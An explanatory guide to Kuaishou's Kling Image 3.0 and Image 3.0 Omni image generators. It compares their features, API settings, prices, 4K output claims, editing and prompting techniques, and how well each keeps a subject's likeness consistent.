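# Kling Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni: 4K images, image series and their use in video

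## What Kling launched in February 2026 and which image model does what

Kling AI, a business of the Chinese company Kuaishou, released two AI image generators, Kling Image 3.0 and Kling Image 3.0 Omni, in February 2026 along with two video models. Both generate images from a written description and can use existing images as a guide. Image 3.0 is the standard model. Image 3.0 Omni adds 4K output, meant for posters and large screens, and a mode that makes two to nine connected images in one run. Neither model can be downloaded. Users access them through Kling's website or its API, which lets other software send jobs to Kling.

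Kuaishou, a Beijing-based company listed in Hong Kong, runs a large platform for short videos and live streams. It opened Kling to the public in June 2024 as a video generator, and most of Kling's models still make video. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026) reports that the service had more than 60 million creators, 600 million videos and 30,000 business clients. Kling AI also says that about 70% of its revenue comes from outside China, and that Kuaishou has announced a financing round of nearly $3 billion for it at a valuation of $18 billion. All these figures come from the company, and none is a count of still images.

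### What the models do with a prompt and a reference image

An image generator has learned how words and images go together from a very large number of pictures. The user types a prompt, a description of the picture they want, and the model creates a new picture to match it.

A reference image is a picture the user supplies with the prompt so that the model copies its subject, style or setting. The prompt has to make clear what to copy. In an example from Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026), the reference is a logo and the prompt asks for a mug and a packaging box that carry the logo unchanged. To edit a picture, the user supplies it as the reference and describes the change in the prompt, such as turning a blue cup red.

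Users can also save a character or object in Kling's library as an "element" and reuse it in later jobs by its ID number.

### The launch and the wider release

Different accounts date the launch to 4, 5 or 6 February 2026. *Kling O3实测*, a hands-on test by 302.AI, a Chinese company that resells access to AI models, reports that the series went online late at night on 4 February with no advance notice. Kling's user guide for Image 3.0 is also dated 4 February. Kling AI (2026) formally announced the launch in a press release from Beijing on 5 February, and Kuaishou issued a nearly identical one from Hong Kong on 6 February.

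The releases cover four models, two for video and two for still images. Each pair has a standard model, Video 3.0 or Image 3.0, and a fuller version with "Omni" added to the name. Most of the text is about the video models, which make clips of up to 15 seconds with sound. One short paragraph near the end covers the image models.

At first, only subscribers to Ultra, Kling's most expensive plan, could use any of the four models. Everyone else would get them "soon", but the launch texts give no date. The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step* noted that there were no official details yet on a general release, API access or technical documentation. It cited an estimate by the YouTube channel Theoretically Media that other subscribers would have the models within a week. Kling's later list of plans includes 4K images in every paid plan, so the wider release did happen.

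It is unclear exactly when the API opened. Kling AI's *Overview*, the front page of its developer documentation, announced that the API for the 3.0 series was "now fully available" and listed both image models, but the notice is undated. 302.AI's listing, *Kling V3(Image-to-video)* (2026), gives the date 6 February, but it covers only video, and the date may be that of the model's release rather than the first day of sale. The firmest evidence for images is in *Kling*, the documentation from Alibaba Cloud, which offers both models. Its sample of a finished image job is time-stamped 27 March 2026. Developers could therefore use the image models, at least through Alibaba Cloud, within about seven weeks of the launch.

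### Names that mean the same thing

In the API, Image 3.0 is `kling-v3` and Image 3.0 Omni is `kling-v3-omni`. The two video models have the same identifiers, so the endpoint a developer sends the request to determines whether the result is an image or a video. Some resellers use another name for Image 3.0 Omni. Runware, for example, lists it as *Kling IMAGE O3*.

That "O3" refers back to Image O1, Omni's predecessor from December 2025. *Generate Images with Omni* (2025), from a third-party service that passes jobs on to Kling, compares the two. O1 is limited to 2K, has no series mode and cannot choose the aspect ratio automatically. Kling still offers O1 at the same API address as Omni, and a job sent there without a model name goes to O1. The address for Image 3.0 defaults to kling-v1, Kling's oldest image model.

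The series function goes by several names. The Decoder's report on the launch mentions a "continuous shooting mode", which sounds like a camera's burst setting, while Kling's guides use the name Image Series Mode. Both names refer to the same function. Huanqiu's *可灵3.0系列模型正式上线 真实感和叙事能力全面升级* (2026), a news site's version of the Chinese launch announcement, doesn't mention burst shooting and describes only one new function for making groups of images. It calls this function 系列组图, literally "series image set", and says it is meant to keep style, light and detail the same across the group. Alibaba Cloud calls it storyboard mode, after the row of stills that shows a film's planned shots in order. That name is more helpful than "continuous shooting mode" because the function produces different shots of one story, not near-copies of one moment.

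### Choosing between the two models

The table below is based mainly on Kling AI's two developer reference pages, *Image Generation* for Image 3.0 and *Omni Image Generation* for Omni. For the website, it also draws on Kling AI's own comparison of 29 June 2026, *Kling IMAGE 3.0 and IMAGE 3.0 Omni*.

| | Image 3.0 | Image 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Single pictures from text or references, style transfer, portraits, blending, local edits | Single pictures from text or references, edits, connected series, large-format work |
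| Reference images on the website | Up to 10 | Up to 10 |
| Reference images in the API | 1, plus saved elements (10 in all) | Up to 10, saved elements included |
| Resolution | 1K, 2K | 1K, 2K, 4K |
| Connected series | No | 2 to 9 images, or a number the model picks; 4 unless the user changes it |
| Separate images per job (API) | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Aspect ratios (API) | Square (1:1); wide (21:9, 16:9, 3:2, 4:3); upright (9:16, 2:3, 3:4) | The same eight, or automatic |
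| Subscription | No minimum plan listed | Paid plan for 4K |

Either model can make a single picture at 2K or below. Only Omni can make 4K images or a connected series, and the API also requires it for any job with more than one uploaded reference picture.

Both models can return up to nine separate images from one prompt, but these do not form a series. Alibaba Cloud warns that these images share only a similar style, whereas the series mode is meant to keep characters and scenes consistent across images.

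Developers also write prompts slightly differently for the two models. Image 3.0 has a separate field for things that should not appear in the picture, which works only without a reference image. With Omni, developers put these exclusions in the main prompt.

The available aspect ratios depend on the seller as well as the model. Alibaba Cloud lists only 16:9, 9:16 and 1:1 for both models, so a developer who wants a 21:9 cinema frame would have to go to Kling directly or find another reseller.

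### Plans and prices

Website users spend credits on each generation. Kling AI listed these prices in the self-description quoted above, where it also says it checked the separate developer prices on 29 May 2026.

| Plan | First month | Monthly renewal | Yearly price | Credits per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $6.99 | $8.80 | $79.20 | 660 |
| Pro | $25.99 | $32.56 | $293.04 | 3,000 |
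| Premier | $64.99 | $80.96 | $728.64 | 8,000 |
| Ultra | $127.99 | $159.99 | $1,429.99 | 26,000 |

The free Basic plan includes no monthly credits, and Kling describes it as suited to trying the service and to personal, non-commercial use. The four paid plans all allow commercial use. Failed generations use no credits. Unused monthly credits expire, but credits that users buy separately, from $5 for 330, last two years. Developers pay per image instead.

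All four paid plans include 4K images, so Standard should be enough for Omni's highest resolution. *Generate Images with Omni* is consistent with this, since it marks 4K as "VIP", and "vip" is Kling's internal code for the Standard plan. Ultra adds more credits and early access to new features, though Kling is not quite consistent about which plans get the latter. Kling AI's August 2026 guide, *Kling Image 3.0 Omni* (2026), mentions priority access for both Premier and Ultra, while the plan list gives early access only to Ultra. In February, only Ultra subscribers got early access.

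### Where Kling's own descriptions disagree

Kling's pages on these models disagree, most of all over 4K. Kuaishou's press release introduces Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni together as "now supporting 2K and 4K ultra-high-definition output", although the heading above that sentence names only Omni. The Chinese launch text also lists 4K for both models. *Kling Image 3.0 Advanced* (2026), a Kling AI guide dated 30 March, attributes native 4K to Image 3.0 by name.

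The developer documentation contradicts this. It allows only 1K and 2K for kling-v3, and offers 4K only for kling-v3-omni. Kling AI's *Image Models*, a chart of what each model supports, shows the same split, as does Alibaba Cloud. These settings are better evidence than launch copy because a job won't run unless the software follows them. The June comparison also reserves 4K for Omni, so the website and the API agree on this. But it assigns direct 2K output to Omni as well, although the API accepts 2K for Image 3.0. For Image 3.0 on the website, Kling refers readers to the resolution shown in the product, so the menu there is the place to check.

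Kling's March guide is a weak source for other reasons too. Although it covers still images, it calls the model with long prompts and 4K output Video 3.0 Omni. It gives prompt limits of 500 characters for the standard version and 2,000 for Omni, but the documentation for both image models allows 2,500. It also describes a slider for the weight of each reference image and a "seed" number that keeps the layout steady between attempts. Neither 3.0 image model has API fields for these. The controls may exist on the website, but it would be unwise to plan a project around them before seeing them there.

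Kling also gives different figures for how many reference images Image 3.0 accepts, and both may be right. The user guide and the June comparison list a maximum of 10. The API has a field for only one picture, and Alibaba Cloud states that the model accepts only one input image. Website users can go by the guide, but developers should go by the documentation and send jobs with several pictures to Omni. Image 3.0 also accepts saved elements through the API, up to a total of 10 including the uploaded picture, which partly gets around the limit. A developer could combine several characters this way, but each one must first be saved in the library.

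Sources also differ on which model handles editing. In June, Kling presented local edits (changes to one part of a picture) as a strength of Image 3.0 and left them out of its summary of Omni. AlternativeTo's *Kling 3.0 brings enhanced realism* divides the functions in the same way. Yet Kling's August guide to Omni has a section on local edits, and image editing appears in the API price list under Omni but not under Image 3.0. Either model should therefore handle an edit on the website, but Omni is the safer choice in the API.

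Kling also leaves it unclear whether a series can start from text alone. The June comparison lists "Text-to-Image Series" among Omni's functions, but the rest of the page mentions only series that start from one or more images. The chart of supported functions lists series only under image-to-image. The API page makes reference images optional and attaches no condition to the series setting, so it does not settle the question. To avoid a failed job, a developer can first generate a single image and submit it as the reference for the series.

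## How an image is generated and what 4K output adds

Kuaishou has published little about how its 3.0 image models work. Kling AI describes its image and video models as diffusion transformers, a common type of generator, but there appears to be no technical paper on Image 3.0 or Image 3.0 Omni. The nearest source is the *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (2025), by Chen, Ci, Du and colleagues at Kuaishou. It came out about seven weeks before the 3.0 launch and covers Kling-Omni, the video model that Kling sells as O1. Many image generators use the same basic method, so the report is a reasonable guide to the main steps, though its details may not apply to the image models.

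### From prompt to pixels

A neural network works with numbers, so the software first has to convert the prompt and any reference images into them. A text encoder splits the prompt into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the pixels of each reference image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The latent keeps the image's shapes, colours and textures but takes far less computing power to process.

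Generation itself starts from a latent full of random noise, which a diffusion model removes in steps. The model learns this in training, when developers mix noise into real pictures and have the network estimate what they added. One common way to write the mixture is

z_t = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

Here z is the latent of a real picture, ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). To make a new picture, the model starts at t = 1 and works back to 0. The prompt and references guide each step, so the noise gradually becomes a picture that matches them.

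A diffusion transformer does this with a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. The transformer treats small patches of the latent as tokens and compares them with one another through a mechanism called attention. This helps keep distant parts of the picture consistent, so that a red lamp on one side of a room can cast a red reflection on the other. Kling-Omni processes text and images together in this way, so the word "jacket" in the prompt can affect the same part of the picture as the jacket in a reference image.

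When no noise remains, the VAE's decoder turns the latent back into pixels.

### What the Kling-Omni paper adds

Kling-Omni also has a Prompt Enhancer, a language model that reads the user's text and images before generation starts. It infers what the user probably wants and rewrites the prompt to resemble the descriptions in the training data. Chen and colleagues trained it on examples, then rewarded it for prompts that were accurate, detailed and plausible. They report that it "significantly boosts" the results, but give no figures.

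A super-resolution module then enlarges the generator's output and adds fine detail. It is relevant to Kling's claims about 4K, discussed below.

Kuaishou calls the combined input of words, pictures and video "multimodal visual language", or MVL. The text structures the request, and the pictures show details that are hard to describe, such as a particular face or the exact position of an object. In Image 3.0 Omni's API, developers can refer to each uploaded picture by number in the prompt, for example to put the person from image 1 into the car from image 2. MVL does not directly affect the image's resolution.

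The researchers trained the video generator in four stages:

1. **Pre-training.** The model learned from a large set of videos with text descriptions, some short and some very detailed. The researchers also included tasks that turn a still image into video.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** They added tasks with reference images and edits, then continued with a smaller set of high-quality examples.
3. **Preference training.** People compared several videos made from the same input. The researchers used a method called direct preference optimization to make the model more likely to produce the kind people preferred. The comparisons focused on motion and on whether the picture held together.
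4. **Distillation.** They trained a faster version to reproduce the results of the slow one. This cut the number of times the network has to run for each video from 150 to 10.

To test the model, the team built OmniVideo-1.0, a benchmark of more than 500 cases. Experts and professional annotators compared pairs of videos without knowing which model had made them, and rated Kling-Omni's as better, about the same or worse. They compared it with Google's Veo 3.1 for videos based on reference images and with Runway Aleph for video editing. The team claims "varying degrees of superiority" in every category, and the paper shows the scores only in a chart. The blind comparison is a strength, but Kuaishou chose the cases and ran the test itself. The test also covered only video, so it provides no score for still images at any resolution.

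### What may carry over to the image models

Kling AI says its image models use diffusion transformers and the MVL approach, so the outline above should apply to them. Kling AI also describes Video 3.0 Omni as an upgrade of Video O1, which links the paper more closely to the current video models than to the image models.

They may even have a different origin. *Generate Images with Omni* includes a sample response from Kling's servers with a setting named "kolors_version", whose value is "3.0-omni". Kolors is Kuaishou's own line of image generators, which suggests that Image 3.0 Omni belongs to it. The setting's name could also be an old label that the engineers never changed.

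It would therefore be a mistake to quote the 10-step process, the four training stages, the test results or the Prompt Enhancer as facts about Image 3.0. WavespeedAI's *Kwaivgi Kling Image O3 Text To Image*, a reseller's page for Image 3.0 Omni, advertises a "Built-in Prompt Enhancer", but this may be the reseller's own tool. If an image contains things that were not in the prompt, a rewritten prompt is one possible cause.

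### Pixel dimensions and print sizes

The names 1K, 2K and 4K give the approximate side length of a square image, which is 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 pixels. Other shapes have about the same total number of pixels. The table shows the exact sizes Runware lists for Image 3.0 Omni and adds the print size at 300 dots per inch, a common standard for sharp prints seen up close. For upright images, the width and height are swapped.

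| Aspect ratio | 1K (pixels) | 2K (pixels) | 4K (pixels) | 2K print (inches) | 4K print (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1024 × 1024 | 2048 × 2048 | 4096 × 4096 | 6.8 × 6.8 | 13.7 × 13.7 |
| 3:2 | 1248 × 832 | 2496 × 1664 | 4992 × 3328 | 8.3 × 5.5 | 16.6 × 11.1 |
| 4:3 | 1168 × 880 | 2336 × 1760 | 4736 × 3520 | 7.8 × 5.9 | 15.8 × 11.7 |
| 16:9 | 1360 × 768 | 2720 × 1536 | 5440 × 3072 | 9.1 × 5.1 | 18.1 × 10.2 |
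| 21:9 | 1552 × 656 | 3104 × 1312 | 6272 × 2688 | 10.3 × 4.4 | 20.9 × 9.0 |

A 1K image has about 1 million pixels, a 2K image about 4 million and a 4K image nearly 17 million. Runware's *Kling IMAGE 3.0* lists the same dimensions for Image 3.0 at 1K and 2K. Alibaba Cloud's example output sizes, 1024 × 1024 and 1360 × 768, match the 1K figures.

4K output is useful for print. At 300 dots per inch, an upright 3:4 image at 4K easily covers an A4 page and falls just short of A3, while a 2K image is too small even for A4. A 2:3 image at 4K has only about 139 dots per inch when printed as a 24 × 36 inch poster. That can be enough for viewing from across a room, but the poster may look soft up close.

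On a screen, the benefit of 4K output depends on the display. A 4K television has 3840 × 2160 pixels, the same frame size Runware gives for Kling's widescreen 4K video. A 16:9 still at 2K must be enlarged to fill that screen. A 4K still has about twice as many pixels as the screen can show, which leaves room to crop.

Most 4K sizes are exactly double the 2K sizes, except at 4:3 and 21:9. At 4K, a 4:3 image is 64 pixels wider than double the 2K size, and a 21:9 image is 64 pixels wider and 64 pixels taller. This changes the shape slightly, so a designer who has fitted text around a 2K draft may need to adjust the crop.

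### Whether the 4K output is "native"

In its August guide, Kling AI calls the 2K and 4K output of Image 3.0 Omni "native", meaning that the pixels are "generated at full scale from the beginning of the process". Upscaling instead uses separate software to enlarge a finished image and fill in the missing detail. Kling AI claims that upscaling cannot produce the same texture and colour transitions.

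A model can deliver a 4K file directly in at least two ways. It can run the whole diffusion process at full size, as Kling's definition describes, or it can generate a smaller image and enlarge it with a built-in super-resolution module. Both take one request and return one 4K image, so the user sees no difference. The API settings show that Omni delivers 4K directly, but not which method it uses.

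Kling-Omni, the earlier video model, generates a low-resolution latent, and a second diffusion model, the super-resolution module, turns this into a more detailed one. Chen and colleagues give efficiency as the reason. A 4K still has 16 times as many pixels as a 1K still, so with the same compression it also has 16 times as many tokens. If the transformer compared every token with every other, it would make about 256 times as many comparisons. Kling-Omni's super-resolution module saves work by comparing tokens only within small windows, which shift by half their width in every other layer so that information can pass between neighbouring areas.

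This kind of built-in enlargement has an advantage over an ordinary upscaler because the module can still use the prompt and reference images. If a product label is only a smudge in the small version, the module can draw on the label in the reference. An ordinary upscaler usually has only the finished picture. One tool in Cloudflare's catalogue, for example, takes an image and offers settings to enhance fine textures and "improve realism". The result may look sharp, but the added detail is guesswork.

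The paper shows that Kuaishou was using super-resolution shortly before the launch, but it covers a different model, so it doesn't prove that Image 3.0 Omni uses the technique. Kling's claim that Omni generates every pixel at full scale is therefore plausible but unproven. The unusual 4:3 and 21:9 sizes rule out simply doubling the listed 2K image, but the model could still start from an unlisted size.

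The best evidence would be for Kling to publish the size of the latent that the image generator works on. Outsiders could run some tests of their own:

- Shrink a 4K image to 2K, enlarge it again with ordinary resizing and compare it with the original. If the two look almost identical, the 4K file contains little extra detail. If they differ a lot, the detail is there, but it could still come from a super-resolution module.
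- Time the same prompt many times at each resolution. Full-size generation should take much longer at 4K, though faster hardware or a queue could hide the difference.
- Compare direct 4K images with 2K images from the same prompts enlarged by a good upscaler. This would test whether direct output looks better, which is what most users care about.

Kling's guide shows samples at 1K, 2K and 4K, but no upscaled image for comparison. Subscribers on higher plans could make one, since Kling AI's *Kling 3.0 Credit Cost* lists "image upscaling" among those plans' benefits.

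### API prices and a sample budget

In May 2026, Kling AI listed both 3.0 models at $0.028 per image at 1K or 2K. A 4K image from Omni cost $0.056, twice the price of a 2K image for four times the pixels. Runware charges the same for Omni.

Suppose a designer wants to try 20 versions of a poster and then make two finals. Making the drafts at 1K and the finals at 4K costs:

- 20 drafts × $0.028 = $0.56
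- 2 finals × $0.056 = $0.112
- Total: $0.672

Making all 22 images at 4K would cost $1.232, which is $0.56 more. The cheaper approach saves about 45%. Kling AI also recommends starting at a lower resolution and switching to 4K for the final image.

API users may as well draft at 2K, which costs the same as 1K. The larger drafts show more detail, and one may already be good enough to use. The main reason to choose 1K is speed, if it proves faster. Kling says the number of credits charged on its website depends on the resolution, so users there may want to check the price shown before choosing.

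Kling's first image model is cheaper still, at $0.0035 per image, or $0.07 for 20 drafts. It would be useful for testing rough ideas, but its pictures are a poor preview of what Omni will make from the same prompt.

### Running the same prompt again at 4K

A 4K rerun will probably differ from the draft, which the sample budget does not account for. Each generation starts from different random noise, so even an identical prompt can produce another face, camera angle or layout.

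Many generators let users control this with a seed, a number that determines the starting noise. Cloudflare's documentation for another image model describes its seed as a setting for "reproducible generations". Adobe's *Generate videos using Kling* explains that reusing the seed, prompt and settings with a Kling video model gives similar clips. But Kling AI's API has no seed field for the 3.0 image models. Runware reports a seed with each finished image, but its list of inputs for the model doesn't include one.

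A seed might not solve the problem anyway. A 4K latent is larger than a 1K latent and needs more noise values, so the same seed often gives a different composition at a different size.

There are three ways around this:

- **Use the draft as a reference.** The developer uploads the chosen draft to Omni, sets the resolution to 4K and asks it to keep the composition, subject and colours unchanged. This is still a new generation, so faces, hands and lettering need another check.
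- **Upscale the draft.** This is the safest choice when the layout has to stay the same. The upscaler may still alter fine detail.
- **Make the drafts at 4K.** Any version the client likes is then ready to use. For the 22 images above, this costs only $0.56 extra.

The second run may take several attempts. In the example, the designer could make 12 finals at 4K before the total cost matched that of making all 22 images at that size. For a single poster, the designer's time probably matters more than the difference in price. For thousands of product images, it makes sense to draft at 2K and enlarge only the ones that need it.

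A 4K image may also be too large to reuse as a reference, because Kling's API accepts reference files of up to 10 MB. An uncompressed square 4K image takes about 50 MB, and even a PNG, which compresses without losing detail, may exceed the limit. A high-quality JPG or a smaller copy should fit.

### Generation times

Published times for the 3.0 image models range from under half a minute to almost five minutes, but none is specifically for 4K.

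Alibaba Cloud tells developers to expect generating images to take one to two minutes, though two square 1K images took about 23 seconds in its sample job. Runware lists about 30 and 31 seconds for two 2K images that Omni made from text alone. Two others at 2K, each with two reference pictures, took 4 minutes 13 seconds and 4 minutes 52 seconds. BudgetPixel, another reseller, gave a median of 36 seconds in October 2026 for what it calls Kling v3, but didn't state the resolution.

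Runware's examples suggest that reference images can slow a job considerably, but four examples are too few for a reliable estimate, and a busy server could explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues also found that large numbers of reference images and videos slowed Kling-Omni, so much that they built a cache to store and reuse intermediate results. The cache roughly doubled the speed.

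Before running a large 4K job, a developer should time a small batch with the same number of references. The software should save the results promptly, because Kling deletes generated images after 30 days.

### What can go wrong at 4K

More pixels don't make a picture more accurate. A distant face that looks fine at 1K may show uneven eyes in a large print of the same scene. There seem to be no published failure rates for Omni at 4K, but some problems are common in high-resolution generation.

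A diffusion model that has seen few very large pictures in training may fill a large area by repeating a small pattern. Bricks, leaves or roof tiles then recur at regular intervals, or a second copy of an object appears in an empty part of the scene. Skin pores can be too evenly spaced. These faults are easy to miss when the whole image is fitted to a laptop screen.

Seams are another possible fault if the model enlarges its images in sections. The sharpness or grain may change along a straight line, or a thin cable may shift slightly where two sections meet. Kling-Omni's shifting windows let neighbouring areas share information, which should reduce this risk. It is unknown whether Omni's image generator works the same way.

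For product images, invented detail is often the most serious problem. If a handbag is 300 pixels wide in the reference and 2,000 pixels wide in the finished 4K image, the finished bag has about 44 pixels for every one in the reference. The model has to make up most of the stitching and leather grain, and the result may look convincing. Kling AI recommends 4K for showing the fine grain of a product, but the model can't copy grain that the reference doesn't show. A sharp close-up gives it more detail to copy. For logos, small print or anything else a customer will rely on, adding the real artwork afterwards in an image editor is safer.

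Before approving an image, the user should view it at 100%, so that each image pixel takes up one screen pixel, and check the faces, hands, lettering and repeated textures. For a poster, it also helps to print a small section at final size. If the composition is good and only one area is wrong, a local edit may fix it. If the same texture fault appears throughout, regenerating the image at 2K and upscaling it may work better than another attempt at 4K.

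## Editing images and keeping a subject the same

Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni edit a picture by generating a new image, so parts that should stay the same, such as a face or a logo, can change. A precise prompt reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Giving each reference a role

A reference image usually contains more than the user wants from it. A portrait, for example, also shows clothes, a background and lighting, and the model may copy any of them. Kling AI therefore recommends stating which reference the model should follow for each part of the picture.

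Suppose a shop wants to show its handbag on a woman in a café. The steps could be:

1. **Upload the references.** Image 1 shows the woman, image 2 the handbag, image 3 the café and image 4 an old film photo with the right colours.
2. **Give each one a role.** "Use the woman from image 1, the handbag from image 2 and the café from image 3. Take only the colours from image 4."
3. **State what must stay.** "Keep her face and hair, and the bag's shape, clasp and logo."
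4. **State what must change.** "Seat her by the window with the bag on her lap. Replace her coat with a white shirt."
5. **Check the result against each reference**, not just for whether it looks good.

It helps to name the details that should stay the same. In one of Kling's clothing examples, the prompt lists zips and patterns as details to preserve, which is clearer than asking for "the same clothes".

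Kling's own prompts are not always clear. One is an instruction to replace an elderly man in image 2 with the man from image 1 and "replicate the man's expression", which could mean either man's expression. "Give him the elderly man's expression" would be unambiguous.

Developers using Omni's API refer to an uploaded picture by a label in three pairs of angle brackets, such as `<<<image_1>>>`. However, one of Kling AI's code samples uses only two pairs and sends an Omni job to the address for Image 3.0, which doesn't list Omni among its models. It is safer to follow the field descriptions and test a single image before automating anything.

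### Prompt formulas

Kling AI gives advice for three common tasks in its Image 3.0 guide:

| Task | What to write | Kling's example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | "Keep everything else unchanged", then the object and its new state | Change the cup's material to glass |
| New picture of the same person | Keep the facial features, then give the hairstyle, clothing, action, background, lighting and atmosphere | Long hair, a red coat, waving, a snowy street, soft evening light, a cosy mood |
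| Change of position | The exact direction or final position | Turn a boy so that his head points down |

For the last task, Kling gives "Switch the boy's head and feet direction" as an example of a bad prompt. It could mean turning the boy upside down, bending his body or even swapping his head and feet. Kling's good prompt, "Rotate the boy in the image so that his head is facing downward", specifies one movement and where the head should end up.

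The face formula works for a similar reason. If the user leaves out the clothing or background, the model has to choose one or copy it from the reference. Filling in every part of the formula leaves fewer details for the model to choose, but a long list also contains more instructions that the model may miss.

### Local edits by text, arrow, selection and doodle

Text alone is enough for a local edit when the object is easy to identify. Kling's examples include making a cat smaller and turning a wooden table to stone. In its August guide, Kling AI also suggests adding a dog at a character's feet or giving a wall an exact colour with a hex code, a six-character colour code. Light and shadow vary the shade across a wall, so the recoloured area may not match the code at every point.

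When words are awkward, users can mark the picture:

- **Arrow:** It can point to a person to delete, show where the camera should stand or set the direction and colour of the light.
- **Selection:** The user outlines one or more areas, then asks the model to remove the objects inside them, recolour clothing or add flowers from another image.
- **Doodle:** A rough drawing shows the shape of a hat, a new pose or the layout of a background.

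An arrow is useful for picking out one person in a crowd, where "the man on the left" could describe several people. A doodle is better for showing a shape or pose.

Kling AI says Omni offers "mask-based" editing, in which the user paints over the area to change. In March, it also described a "redraw intensity" setting from 0 to 1, with higher values giving the model more freedom inside the mask. But the API has no field for a mask or for this setting with either 3.0 model, so developers would have to mark the area on the picture itself before uploading it, and the marks could remain in the result.

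The API documentation for Image 3.0 lists two settings for the strength of a reference, but Kling AI says they work only with older models.

If everything outside the edit must match the original exactly, it is safer to finish in an ordinary image editor. The user places the new version over the original and keeps only the changed area. The two pictures have to line up, so this works for replacing a cup but not for changing the camera angle.

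### Style, camera and lighting

For style transfer, the basic prompt is "Change the style of Image 1 to that of Image 2". Kling recommends describing the brushwork, colours, composition or materials to copy. Otherwise, the model may copy an object from Image 2 as well as its style. The guide also includes prompts for rendering a picture in materials such as embroidery, glass or clay.

Kling provides short patterns for other changes:

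| Change | Prompt pattern | Some of the options |
|---|---|---|
| View of a character | Generate [view] of the subject | Front, side, back, close-up |
| Camera angle | Change the shooting angle to [ ] | Over the shoulder, front-side diagonal |
| Camera height | Change the shooting height to [ ] | Eye level, high, low |
| Shot size | Change the shot size to [ ] | Long shot, medium shot, extreme close-up |
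| Lighting | Change the lighting and shadow to [ ] | Side light, backlight, soft light |
| Colour tone | Change the color tone to [ ] | Warm, cool, high contrast, black and white |

Some of these changes are riskier than others. Colour tone affects the whole picture, and a photo editor can often adjust it without touching the face. New lighting moves the shadows, which can make a nose or jaw look different. A new camera angle is harder still because the model has to make up parts that the reference doesn't show, such as the back of a jacket seen only from the front.

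Changing the shot size makes it harder to keep a subject the same. To turn a distant shot into a close-up, the model has to invent facial detail that the original lacks. To turn a portrait into a long shot, it has to invent the body and surroundings, and it has fewer pixels for the face.

The guide illustrates these functions with Kling's own showcase images. The company doesn't state how many attempts each one took, so the images show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

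### Lettering

Kling AI claims that Omni can keep existing text or create new signs, captions and brand names "with high accuracy", but gives no error rate. A user who needs exact words should put them in the prompt, say where they go and check every letter in the result.

A logo is harder to check than a word because its letters can be correct while their shape or spacing is wrong. *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image-Edit, another image editor, often lost fine detail such as logos and screens when it combined reference images. The study didn't test Kling, but it makes sense to check these details in any generated product image.

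### Reference images and saved elements

An uploaded reference is convenient for one job. For a character or product that will appear repeatedly, the user can save an element instead. In Kling AI's *Kling Element Library User Guide* (2026), the process for making one from pictures is:

1. Upload a main image, preferably a front view.
2. Check the category that Kling detects, such as character, animal, item, costume or scene.
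3. Add one to three pictures from other angles or with more detail.
4. Enter a name and description, then save the element.

An element stores two to four pictures with a category, name and description. A character can also have a voice, which matters only for video. Kling can also make a character element from a video clip of three to eight seconds. GMI Cloud's *Kling Create Element* offers both methods through its API, but the only use it mentions for the finished elements is in video models. A set of pictures is the safer choice for stills because Kling's guide explicitly allows it for both images and videos.

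On the website, the user types "@" in the prompt and picks the element by name. One of Kling's showcase examples uses "@Butterfly Perfume" to place a saved perfume bottle in an uploaded scene. Developers send the element's ID in a separate list.

Saving an element is free. Non-members can keep up to 30 elements, Standard subscribers 50, Pro and Premier subscribers 150, and Ultra subscribers 500. Users who drop to a lower plan can still use their existing elements, but they can't add or edit any while they are over the new limit.

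Kling can also generate the missing views from one main picture. Each use costs 5 credits, but members get three free uses a day. The feature is useful for an invented character. For a real product, real photographs of the back and sides are better, because the model makes up those views and the element then repeats any errors in later pictures.

The API allows up to 10 references and elements combined, and Alibaba Cloud counts each element as one, however many pictures it contains. An element with four views therefore takes one place, while the same four pictures uploaded separately take four. In theory, a single job could include 40 pictures as 10 four-view elements, but the model may not keep 10 subjects apart, so it makes sense to start with only the elements the picture needs.

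Kling doesn't explain how its models process an element. Setup is free and quick, which suggests that Kling stores the pictures and supplies them with each job rather than training a separate model on the subject. If so, an element keeps the reference pictures better organised but doesn't guarantee the same face each time.

### Input limits

The API has the same basic limits for both 3.0 image models:

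- Files must be JPG, JPEG or PNG and no larger than 10 MB.
- Each side must be at least 300 pixels long.
- The aspect ratio must be between 1:2.5 and 2.5:1.
- The prompt can have up to 2,500 characters.

A panorama of 3,000 × 1,000 pixels is too wide for its height, but cropping it to 2,500 × 1,000 solves the problem. Alibaba Cloud also limits each side to 8,000 pixels and doesn't accept transparency, so a logo with a transparent background needs a solid one before upload.

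Meeting the 300-pixel minimum only gets the file accepted. For a portrait, a sharp crop of the face is more useful than a large photo where the face is tiny.

### When the subject changes

A generated face can be attractive and realistic without looking like the person in the reference image. *MACRO* (2026), a study of image generation from several references, includes a 10-point scale for judging how closely the subject matches. A score of 8 or 9 means the subject is clearly recognisable, with small differences, while 5 to 7 means the result is only a "look-alike". The criteria include the eyes, nose and jawline, as well as logos and clothing that the prompt didn't ask to change.

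In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) tested several current image models, but not Kling, on about 300 subjects. Likeness suffered most after repeated edits, when the subject was small, when the source picture was badly damaged and when several people appeared together. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells a tool for preserving identity, so their results for that tool call for caution. The difficult cases are less surprising, because in each one the model has less clear information about the face.

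Photo restoration, which Kling includes in its guide, has the same problem. A restored face in a blurred family photo may look sharp but not much like the person.

Ren and colleagues measured likeness with a face-recognition network, which turns each face into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists from a subject's real photos and compared the result with the generated face:

s = cos(v, a)

Here v is the list for the generated face and a is the average for the real person. A higher score means a closer match. The researchers also counted how many images passed a chosen score, since an average can hide bad results. Suppose every image in one batch scores 0.6, while half the images in a second batch score 0.9 and half score 0.3. Both batches average 0.6, but with a pass mark of 0.5, all of the first batch passes and only half of the second does.

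A company making hundreds of portraits with Kling could use this method to find likely failures. It would first need to set the pass mark using real photos of the same people. The score can't replace a human check. Ren and colleagues asked the subjects or people who knew them to judge the blind comparisons, because strangers can miss small differences.

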